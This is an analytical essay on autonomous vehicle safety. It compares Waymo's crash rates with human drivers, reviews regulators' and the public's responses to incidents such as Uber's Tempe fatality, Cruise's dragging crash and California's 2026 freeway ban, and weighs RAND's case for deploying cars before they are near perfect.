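Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in its serious-injury category, so at most about three of its crashes through June 2026 can have been fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain a police report.

Teoh and colleagues found no reports of a fatal crash involving any company's driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because they had driven only 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 over Waymo's mileage, and would have none about a third of the time.

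At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had none, this would be strong evidence that its cars kill less often than human drivers. If it had three, the evidence would be inconclusive, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody, and their human death rate includes freeways.

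In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is indirect, as is the sharp fall in serious injuries, but both suggest that Waymo's cars likely kill people less often than human drivers do on surface streets. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the percentage difference.

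### Companies without comparable data

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco using mileage that companies had reported to California. Over about a million miles, Waymo had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, had a much higher rate than the human drivers over three-quarters of a million miles. Although both companies were operating in the city at about the same time, a regulator who judged Cruise by Waymo's results would have greatly underestimated Cruise's crash rate.

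Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but according to IIHS other companies do not. The institute counted ten reportable crashes by Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Tesla's claim to be seven times safer is about cars supervised by a person, so it does not show how often driverless cars crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types to work around the missing mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often. The driverless crashes are also mostly Waymo's. If researchers select only the crashes for which companies entered "none" as the type of driver, 455 of the 456 from 2021 to 2024 are Waymo's, because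 Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They had to go through each crash description by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. With standard mileage reports, regulators could calculate each company's crash rate and notice much sooner if one was becoming more dangerous.

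## How the public and regulators responded to driverless car incidents

In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, although the company had recently reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. Officials and the public often respond to particular incidents in ways that a crash rate would not predict. Blame asymmetry could explain this, and comparing each response with what a human driver would have faced for the same incident helps show whether it does.

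### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, had been looking down, and police found that her phone was streaming a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable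 cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing about a week after the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

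A driver who killed someone in an ordinary car while distracted by a phone could have faced the same charge. But Vasquez was supervising a system that seldom needed her, and people's attention predictably fades in such jobs. Her prosecution is consistent with the experiments in which readers blamed a supervisor more than the machine when both made an error. It does not prove that prosecutors shared this tendency, since a crime by a company is harder to prove than one by a person who was looking at her phone.

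The governor had good reason to stop Uber's tests and investigate after one death, even though no state stops people from driving after a single death. Uber had covered only about 3 million test miles. At the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet as safe as the average driver would have had about a 3% chance of killing anyone over that distance. One death is too little evidence to estimate the fleet's true rate with any precision, but it was unlikely enough to justify a closer look. Arizona let Waymo continue, so the state was responding to Uber's programme and not to driverless cars in general.

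### A jury divides the fault

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided the company's share of the fault. A jury did decide Tesla's share for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

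Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the system's speed control. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

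The jury divided fault much as participants did in laboratory experiments. When Awad and his co-authors described a machine driving under a person's supervision and both made an error, participants gave the machine about 44% of the combined blame. The jury assigned Tesla somewhat less, perhaps because the driver had pressed the accelerator. It also awarded punitive damages nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, although Awad and his co-authors had worried that juries would let manufacturers off.

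Punitive damages are meant to punish a company's conduct, so they need not reflect how the jury divided the blame for the crash. Jurors also heard that Tesla had failed to produce data from the car, which an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered. Tesla denied hiding it. The verdict does not show how much this affected the award, but jurors had a reason to be severe other than prejudice against machines.

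Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left the company to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. The verdict is weak evidence about how juries would treat a driverless car, because it came from a single jury that assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee, the driver supervising the car, and a driverless car has no driver to share the fault.

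### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, lost its California permits after a crash that a human driver started. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet at about 7 mph. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, reports that she suffered broken arms, broken legs and a head injury.

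Few human drivers could have done much about the first impact. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the dragging occurred because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was moving the car out of traffic. They concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV claimed that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise gave a slightly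 different account, in which staff tried to play the whole video over a bad connection and did not mention the dragging, though they knew about it. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It never regained its permit to operate without a driver, and General Motors closed the taxi service.

The DMV had been much more lenient two months earlier. In August 2023 Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal sanctions at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it instead agreed with Cruise that the company would halve its fleet. The October crash was far more serious and exposed a new fault, so one cannot tell from the contrast how much the missing part of the video mattered. Cruise's average crash rate cannot explain the change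 either, because early figures already put it above that of human ride-hail drivers, and another state agency had allowed the company to expand earlier in August.

The company's incomplete account of the crash is enough to explain the suspension, without blame asymmetry. A human driver who dragged a pedestrian and left that out of her statement to the police would also be in trouble for the omission. A regulator has even more reason to care about honesty, because it depends on companies for crash descriptions and mileage. If a company withholds the worst part of one crash, its whole record becomes less believable.

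### KitKat

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over and killed KitKat, a cat who had lived for six years at Randa's Market on San Francisco's 16th Street. Waymo said he had "darted under" the car as it drove away. Two witnesses told Mission Local that he had stood in front of it for about seven seconds before going underneath. The company promised a donation in his honour but declined to release its video.

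About a week later, nearly 70 people gathered outside the shop, where Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, announced a resolution asking the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. Human drivers had killed at least a dozen pedestrians in San Francisco that year, and drivers across the country probably hit more than a million animals annually. If a person had run over a cat, the neighbours might have been upset, but they would have been very unlikely to campaign for a vote on whether to allow human drivers.

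This is the clearest case of a double standard, although part of the reaction was reasonable. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who advises California, said that a person could see a cat go under a car, realize it was still there and check before driving off. The car had no sensors underneath and, according to Cummings, could not infer that the cat was still present. Two years earlier, the Cruise car had failed to detect a woman trapped beneath it. Someone who heard about KitKat could reasonably have wondered whether a driverless car would also fail to detect a small child underneath it.

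That concern supports demanding that Waymo fix the weakness and publish the video, but it is a poor argument for a ban. None of the autonomous vehicle experts Mission Local contacted supported county-by-county votes, and Cummings said they would create a "bureaucratic nightmare". She preferred letting counties ask to close particular areas to the cars.

Many of the protesters' complaints were not about safety. Fielder objected to companies changing neighbourhoods "without our consent", and the Teamsters union, which joined her, represents drivers whose jobs the cars threaten. A lower crash rate would not resolve either complaint.

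### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into lanes closed for construction. The company described the first incidents in a recall report that it filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later reports and the DMV's statements supply the rest of the sequence:

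| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving starts to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes at least eight times |
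| 6 November | A car tries to pass police slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo updates its software again |
| A few days later | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In the May incidents, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo's June update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one.

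These measures did not stop the cars from making the error that the update was meant to correct. The reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in roughly six weeks in the autumn. Either count may be incomplete, and without freeway mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate per mile fell. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system were involved, so replacing the older cars would not have removed the fault.

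The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, the day before Waymo's second update. If this date and the recall notice are both right, six cars entered closed lanes within about a week, three of them after the update. The DMV also cited the incident on Interstate 280, where Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, driving in front of traffic to slow it down. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

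KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV issued the order because it had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" from "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers and equipment were present. The agency added that these had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May. Waymo had therefore already had a chance to fix the problem. In May an official could reasonably have accepted that new software would keep the cars out of closed lanes, but by November such a fix had already failed once.

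The order was also narrower than anything the DMV could have imposed on Cruise in 2023. Rules that took effect in April 2026 let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area or type of road, or require a person in the car, without taking away its permit. The DMV did not restrict Waymo's city service. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where the DMV has no authority, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

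### What a human driver would have faced

A person who drove through cones into a closed lane could expect a fine and a point on her licence. California can suspend the licence of a driver who collects four points in a year. If Waymo's software counted as one driver, 11 violations in six weeks would put it far over that limit. If each car counted as a separate driver, hardly any would have more than one point.

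The right way to count depends on the purpose. A regulator comparing how often people and machines make this mistake has to divide the number of mistakes by the distance driven, because the software drives as far as thousands of people. She can treat the fleet as one driver when deciding whether the mistake needs correcting, because every car with the same software may do the same thing at the next closure. One restriction on Waymo removes the danger from all its cars, whereas suspending one person's licence does nothing about other careless drivers.

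A company with human drivers is a closer comparison. Federal regulators can order a trucking company off the road as an "imminent hazard", the same phrase the DMV used. If a firm's drivers kept entering construction zones after the firm had promised to retrain them, officials would have good grounds to act before anyone was hurt. Blame asymmetry may have helped the Interstate 280 video spread, but it isn't needed to explain the order.

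Waymo's best argument is that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, as a spokesperson told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. This is relevant but weak evidence. Even if all 11 autumn entries were harmless, that would rule out only a very high risk. If each entry had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in 11 entries (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still if several cars entered the same closure, because their outcomes would not be fully independent.

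Human drivers crash in work zones, where close to 900 people die each year in the United States. But nobody seems to have counted how often people drive into fully closed freeway lanes, so the DMV could not have shown that Waymo's cars were worse at this than the average driver. It acted on a standard it would apply to any driver, which is to stay out of a closed lane.

### Why the city record does not settle the matter

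Waymo's favourable comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes a journalist who observed that the industry had expected freeways to be the easy part, since they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns. But a car's success at avoiding pedestrians in a city is weak evidence that it will recognise a line of cones at 65 mph. At that speed, a car also has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so a mistake is more likely to kill.

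Adding freeway miles to the average would not solve the problem, because city driving would swamp them. Suppose that 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, that human drivers had one injury crash per million miles there, and that Waymo had two. These freeway figures are invented, but the city figures are Waymo's:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Share of miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
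| City streets | 95% | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Freeways | 5% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 0.74 | 3.63 |

Waymo's cars could be twice as dangerous as human drivers on freeways and still have 80% fewer injury crashes overall. Their real freeway record may be much better, but the overall figure would be almost the same either way.

Human drivers are also safer per mile on freeways than on city streets, so Waymo has a lower rate to beat there. A good freeway average could still hide a danger to road workers, because they are few compared with the drivers and passengers going past them. This would be another case of risk transfer, like that of the cyclists in the hypothetical city.

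Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that another reason for caution is that Waymo's software keeps changing. These changes matter more on freeways than in cities because the last two updates failed to remove a known freeway fault. Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks expanding companies will have to be "magnitudes safer". The freeway order does not depend on that standard, since it calls for Waymo to correct a particular behaviour and does not specify how much safer than human drivers its cars must be.

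### Conditions for return

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Waymo can submit evidence of its corrections for review, but Potter says the agency has given no timetable.

The published conditions do not specify how reliable the cars must be, which determines how much evidence Waymo needs. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a million uneventful miles on open freeway would add almost no evidence. Tests with a specialist behind the wheel could supply some of the encounters at little risk to workers, and simulation could supply more if Waymo showed that the simulation reproduced the earlier failures.

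Waymo's two recalls of 19 November concern closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they apply to all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo still had no final remedy for the freeway fault on 28 November. Its driverless cars were still off freeways nationwide at the start of December.

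### Average safety, repeated faults and candour

Regulators acted more severely when Waymo's cars drove harmlessly past cones than when one hit a child near a school in January 2026, which suggests that they were not responding mainly to harm. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records NHTSA's investigation of the collision, which counted one injury. But in June, the California State Assembly listed only Cruise and Pony.ai, not Waymo, as companies against which the DMV had ever taken action.

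Waymo said that a child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the crash revealed no obvious fault to correct, and restricting the cars might have left children in more danger.

Repeated faults have drawn a more consistent response, even without injuries. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists this as the first of the events that led Waymo to file a recall that December. The freeway order was also a response to repeated faults, but by November 2026 a first remedy had failed and the DMV no longer left the decision to the company.

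A lack of candour mattered most in the Cruise case and may have raised the damages against Tesla. Waymo lost goodwill in the neighbourhood by refusing to release the KitKat video, but no regulator accused it of hiding evidence from the state.

None of the responses depended on a calculated crash rate. Arizona's suspension of Uber came closest, since a death after so few miles suggested a poor average, but the governor acted on a single crash. Officials have good reason not to wait for averages, because a new fault shows up in them only after enough people have been hurt. But acting on faults alone can also lead to crashes, because some passengers who would have taken a driverless car on the freeway will now drive themselves. Any resulting crashes will be ordinary ones that nobody connects with the order.

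## The RAND proposal to deploy before the technology is nearly perfect

When driverless cars are kept off the road, some of the people who would have ridden in them drive instead and crash. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to estimate this harm for the United States. *The Enemy of Good* compares three thresholds for putting the cars on sale: 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Waiting for a larger margin did not save lives in the long run in any of the futures that Kalra and Groves examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

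The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, had already warned federal regulators that slowing the technology might increase road deaths. Kalra and Groves added a way to calculate how many more there would be.

### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars, using assumptions supplied by its users. Users first describe a future without driverless cars, including how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become. They then choose when driverless cars arrive, how quickly and widely they spread, how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at launch and how fast they improve. They also decide whether cars already on the road receive the improvements. If not, cars from the first year remain only as safe as they were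 at launch until their owners scrap them.

Kalra and Groves compared the thresholds under 500 combinations of assumptions. The 10% threshold saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all combinations in the short term and in all of them in the long term. The stricter thresholds came close only if the cars improved rapidly without being in wide use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports savings of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, but the passage it quotes from the report gives savings of up to hundreds of thousands even in the short term.

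RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

### Where the saved lives come from

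A rough reconstruction of RAND's comparison assumes that 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars, that the cars spread and improve at a steady pace, and that they cause no extra driving. On these assumptions, the early launch saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and the late launch saves 432,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's, whose scenario has travel growing, but their ratio is almost the same. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, and the rest are saved later, when the cars are very safe and already common.

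Changing the safety of the first cars therefore makes little difference:

| Launch | Safety at launch | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer than the average driver | 840,000 |
| 2020 | As safe as the average driver | 837,000 |
| 2020 | 10% more dangerous | 834,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 432,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 864,000 |

In the first three rows, the cars still become 90% safer by 2035. A car that starts out more dangerous than the average driver does nearly as well as RAND's car, because few people own one before it improves. On its own, then, the arithmetic supports launching cars before they are 10% safer than the average driver, or even as safe, as long as launching early is what makes them better. If, as in the last row, five years of testing were enough to make the cars 90% safer, and people then took them up as quickly as in RAND's late launch, waiting would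 cause no extra deaths.

Kalra and Groves had reason to think that testing would not be enough, because the software learns from experience of different roads and weather, and the test fleets in 2017 were small. Waymo's record is some evidence against their view. The reduction in its injury crashes has stayed close to 80% since its first 7.1 million driverless miles, so it apparently made most of its progress through supervised testing and simulation, before it had many driverless cars. The software may still have learned something after that, since the percentage held steady while the cars were moving into new cities. But Cruise, which had a much worse early record, closed before more experience could improve it.

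RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the report. Anyone who distrusts the assumptions can change them in RAND's online version of the model.

The three thresholds can now be compared with an actual driving record. Waymo would meet the 75% threshold but miss the 90% one on injury crashes in cities, and it would meet both on serious-injury crashes. For a company with results like these, the case against delay no longer depends on future learning. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* makes that case against Senator Josh Hawley, who has called for a ban on autonomous vehicles. RAND's original question is still open for companies whose cars may be only slightly safer than people, or whose crash rates nobody knows.

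### Backlash

Suppose again that 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and that driverless cars do a tenth of the driving. Average drivers would cause 4,000 deaths over those miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If a backlash against the early cars delays the better ones by a year, the lives lost to the delay would equal the lives the early cars save in nine years.

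Groves feared a much worse outcome, in which an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years" (quoted in Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). At 3,600 lives a year, that delay would mean 72,000 lives lost. Using the 10% safer car for ten years would save 4,000, which would not justify even a 6% risk of such a delay. But if early use brings the better cars forward by a year, it saves another 3,600 lives that the simple comparison leaves out.

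This is why Kalra and Groves did not recommend a 10% threshold, though Koopman and Widen credit them with popularising it. Their report concludes that requiring cars to be just better than the average human driver may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra told RAND much the same.

So far, officials have mostly punished the company involved, as they did with Uber and Cruise, and let its rivals carry on. A 20-year freeze therefore looks unlikely, though a worse crash might change that.

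Still, a margin would reduce the number of crashes that could set off a backlash. If self-driving cars did a tenth of all driving, cars 10% safer than human drivers would kill about 3,600 people a year, or ten a day, while cars 90% safer would kill 400 a year. People could object to ten deaths a day from a new product without being biased, and a backlash would lead to deaths even if prejudice caused it. The risk of backlash therefore justifies some margin, though the argument is weaker for a small fleet, which would have few fatal crashes at either level of safety. A regulator could reasonably ask for a larger margin as the fleet grows.

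### Uncertainty about the true crash rate

All these figures treat the car's safety as known. An official deciding about a new model has only an estimate, and a simple rule for using it is to compare expected deaths. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the car is twice as safe as the average driver and a 20% chance that it is twice as dangerous. Over miles on which people would cause 4,000 deaths a year, she should expect:

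0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 8,000 = 3,200 deaths

The car is most likely 50% safer, but its expected safety gain is only 20%, because the bad outcome would add many more deaths than the good one would prevent. If she had put the chance of the bad outcome at 40%, she should expect 4,400 deaths and refuse full deployment, even though the car would still probably be safer than people. Requiring a margin on the best estimate guards against deploying such a car. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, describes the same difficulty at certification, when nobody can easily tell whether a new type will be as safe as hoped or is a rare dangerous one that kills many people before its makers correct the design.

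Whether to wait for more data depends on where the data come from and on how easily the official can change her mind. Take the first example, with its 80% chance of a good car, and suppose that a year of evidence would settle the question. Over ten years, the expected savings are:

| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Approve now, permanently | 10 × 800 = 8,000 |
| Wait a year, then approve only a good car | 0.8 × 2,000 × 9 = 14,400 |
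| Approve now, withdraw a bad car after a year | 800 + 14,400 = 15,200 |

Waiting is much better than a permanent approval and slightly worse than one she can withdraw. It also helps only if the evidence arrives while the cars are off the road, for example from simulation or another country.

When the car is more likely to be bad, deploying a small fleet limits the deaths while still revealing whether the car is safer than human drivers. With a 40% chance of a bad car, full deployment would cause an expected 400 extra deaths in the first year, and a fleet a hundredth of the size would cause four. Human drivers would cause 40 deaths over the small fleet's miles and the cars would cause either 20 or 80, so it would be clear by the end of the year whether the car was good or bad.

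Disputes about Waymo are often about how much certainty to demand. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, stresses that the company has driven too little for anyone to judge its rate of fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that policymakers routinely act on much weaker evidence than a large fall in serious crashes. The Argument's position is stronger under the expected-harm rule, because uncertainty about deaths justifies discounting the injury figures somewhat, but not ignoring them. Only more driving can provide the missing data on deaths, so the safety margin that uncertainty justifies should shrink as the miles accumulate.

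### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but driverless cars of one make share their software. Koopman and Widen warn that a botched update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network could disable or misdirect hundreds of them at once, and ask what would happen in an earthquake. Zipper describes how a power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. An earlier mass stranding followed a concert that overloaded the mobile network, though the concert was on a different street from the stranded cars.

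A software fault can also appear in several cities at once. Waymo's cars, for example, had trouble with stopped school buses in both Austin and Atlanta, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

A rough calculation shows that a large safety margin gives some protection against a bad update. If driverless cars do a tenth of the driving and are 90% safer than human drivers, they save about 69 lives a week. Suppose an update makes them ten times as dangerous as the average driver, and the company takes a week to notice and reverse it. The cars cause about 690 more deaths that week than human drivers would have, which cancels ten weeks of gains. If the cars had been only 10% safer to begin with, those deaths would have cancelled 90 weeks of gains. With either margin, the company could have limited the extra deaths to about seven by sending the update to one car in a hundred first.

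Fleet-wide faults are therefore a reason to release updates in stages, watch each stage closely and be able to stop the whole fleet quickly. Koopman suggests to Zipper that companies should also "reset the odometer" after a major update, so that old miles no longer count as evidence. Taken strictly, this would prevent any company that keeps improving its software from building a record. A regulator could instead give old miles less weight after a large change.

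Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every car with an update, which they can't do for human habits such as texting while driving. RAND's whole argument relies on this advantage.

### Risk moved onto other people

Total deaths can fall even as some people face greater risk. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all American cars become driverless overnight and deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but all 10,000 are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that the public would reject the cars despite the 30,000 lives saved, and would have good reason to.

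Part of the problem in this example is that the deaths would be so easy to prevent. A company that can stop its cars running red lights ought to do so, however good its average. But the cars would also put children in more danger than before, and a milder example from Koopman isolates that second problem. In it, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, that would mean about 22,600 deaths a year, compared with roughly 40,000 on the roads today. An official who looked only at the total would see a 44% improvement and approve the cars under any required margin up to that size.

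A separate limit for pedestrians, cyclists and children addresses this more directly than raising the margin, and a car that meets the limit needs no larger margin to protect them. Waymo's injury figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that such a limit is achievable on city streets.

Design choices partly determine how a self-driving car distributes risk among road users. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent for a car stopped behind a large truck at an intersection. Moving left would give the car a better view of the traffic light but add a small risk of a collision. The patent assigns being hit by an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%. Multiplying these gives a penalty of 2, which the car weighs against the better view. If engineers set the magnitude for hitting a cyclist too low, the car would take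 more chances with cyclists, and the added risk might be hard to see in the average crash rate.

Koopman asks for less than RAND's 10% improvement in average safety. He thinks matching human drivers on that measure is enough, and that deployment should not wait for further improvement on it. But he adds several other requirements, such as defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no behaviour that would cost a human driver their licence. A car has to meet all of them, however well it does on any one.

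Enough separate requirements could add up to the near-perfect standard that Kalra and Groves warned against. A car that saved 3,600 lives a year might stay off the road because of a fault that killed ten people. The sensible response to such a fault is usually to restrict the cars where it arises, as California did on freeways. Requirements for particular groups also need limits, because if analysts divide road users into enough groups, some group will show an increase by chance. Regulators should therefore name the groups in advance and look for increases too large for chance to explain.

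### Risk without consent

Some philosophers' deeper objection to adding up lives is that pedestrians never agreed to take part. A critic quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars to an experimental cancer drug. If the drug harmed people in a trial, its maker could not avoid the rules by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

The comparison with drug trials is a good argument against treating the public as test subjects, but it can't show that self-driving cars must be safer than human drivers by some margin. Patients in a trial consent to it and pedestrians don't consent to self-driving cars, but they never consented to human drivers either. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm one person may impose on another without violating her rights, and a rule against imposing any chance of harm would prohibit all driving.

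Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable principle in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, and allows exposure only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving arguably passes this test, since most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from traffic. A driverless car that makes the street safer for a pedestrian would pass too, even if she never rides in one. The principle would rule out a car that puts her in more danger now so that engineers can learn from its crashes and protect someone else in 2050.

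RAND's long-run totals can't distinguish these cases, because a life saved in 2060 cancels out a life lost in 2021. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and ask how far officials should discount a future benefit that may never arrive. Their objection rules out deploying cars 10% more dangerous than human drivers, which still save 834,000 lives in the earlier table, but it doesn't rule out RAND's proposal to deploy cars that are 10% safer, provided that the people around the cars are safer too. Consent is therefore a reason to require that the cars be at least as safe as human drivers for everyone exposed to them, but not an obvious reason to require more.

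### Extra driving and cheaper ways to save lives

If driverless cars are pleasant and cheap, people will probably travel further in them. Zipper calculates that if the cars were 20% safer and total driving grew by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). More generally, if driverless cars did all the driving, growth of *g* in total driving would cancel a safety margin of *g*/(1 + *g*). Growth of 30% would cancel a margin of 23%, and growth of 11% would cancel RAND's 10% margin.

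RAND's model includes this extra driving as an input, but the effect still makes a 10% margin look fragile. Koopman would judge the technology by deaths per head of population for the same reason. That measure counts the harm from extra trips but not their benefits, such as taking a blind person to work or a lonely one to see her family. States do not refuse to license an ordinary car because it is cheap to run. A charge per mile or a cap on empty cruising would address the extra traffic more directly than a higher safety threshold. If a regulator has no such powers, extra driving is a fair reason for a margin.

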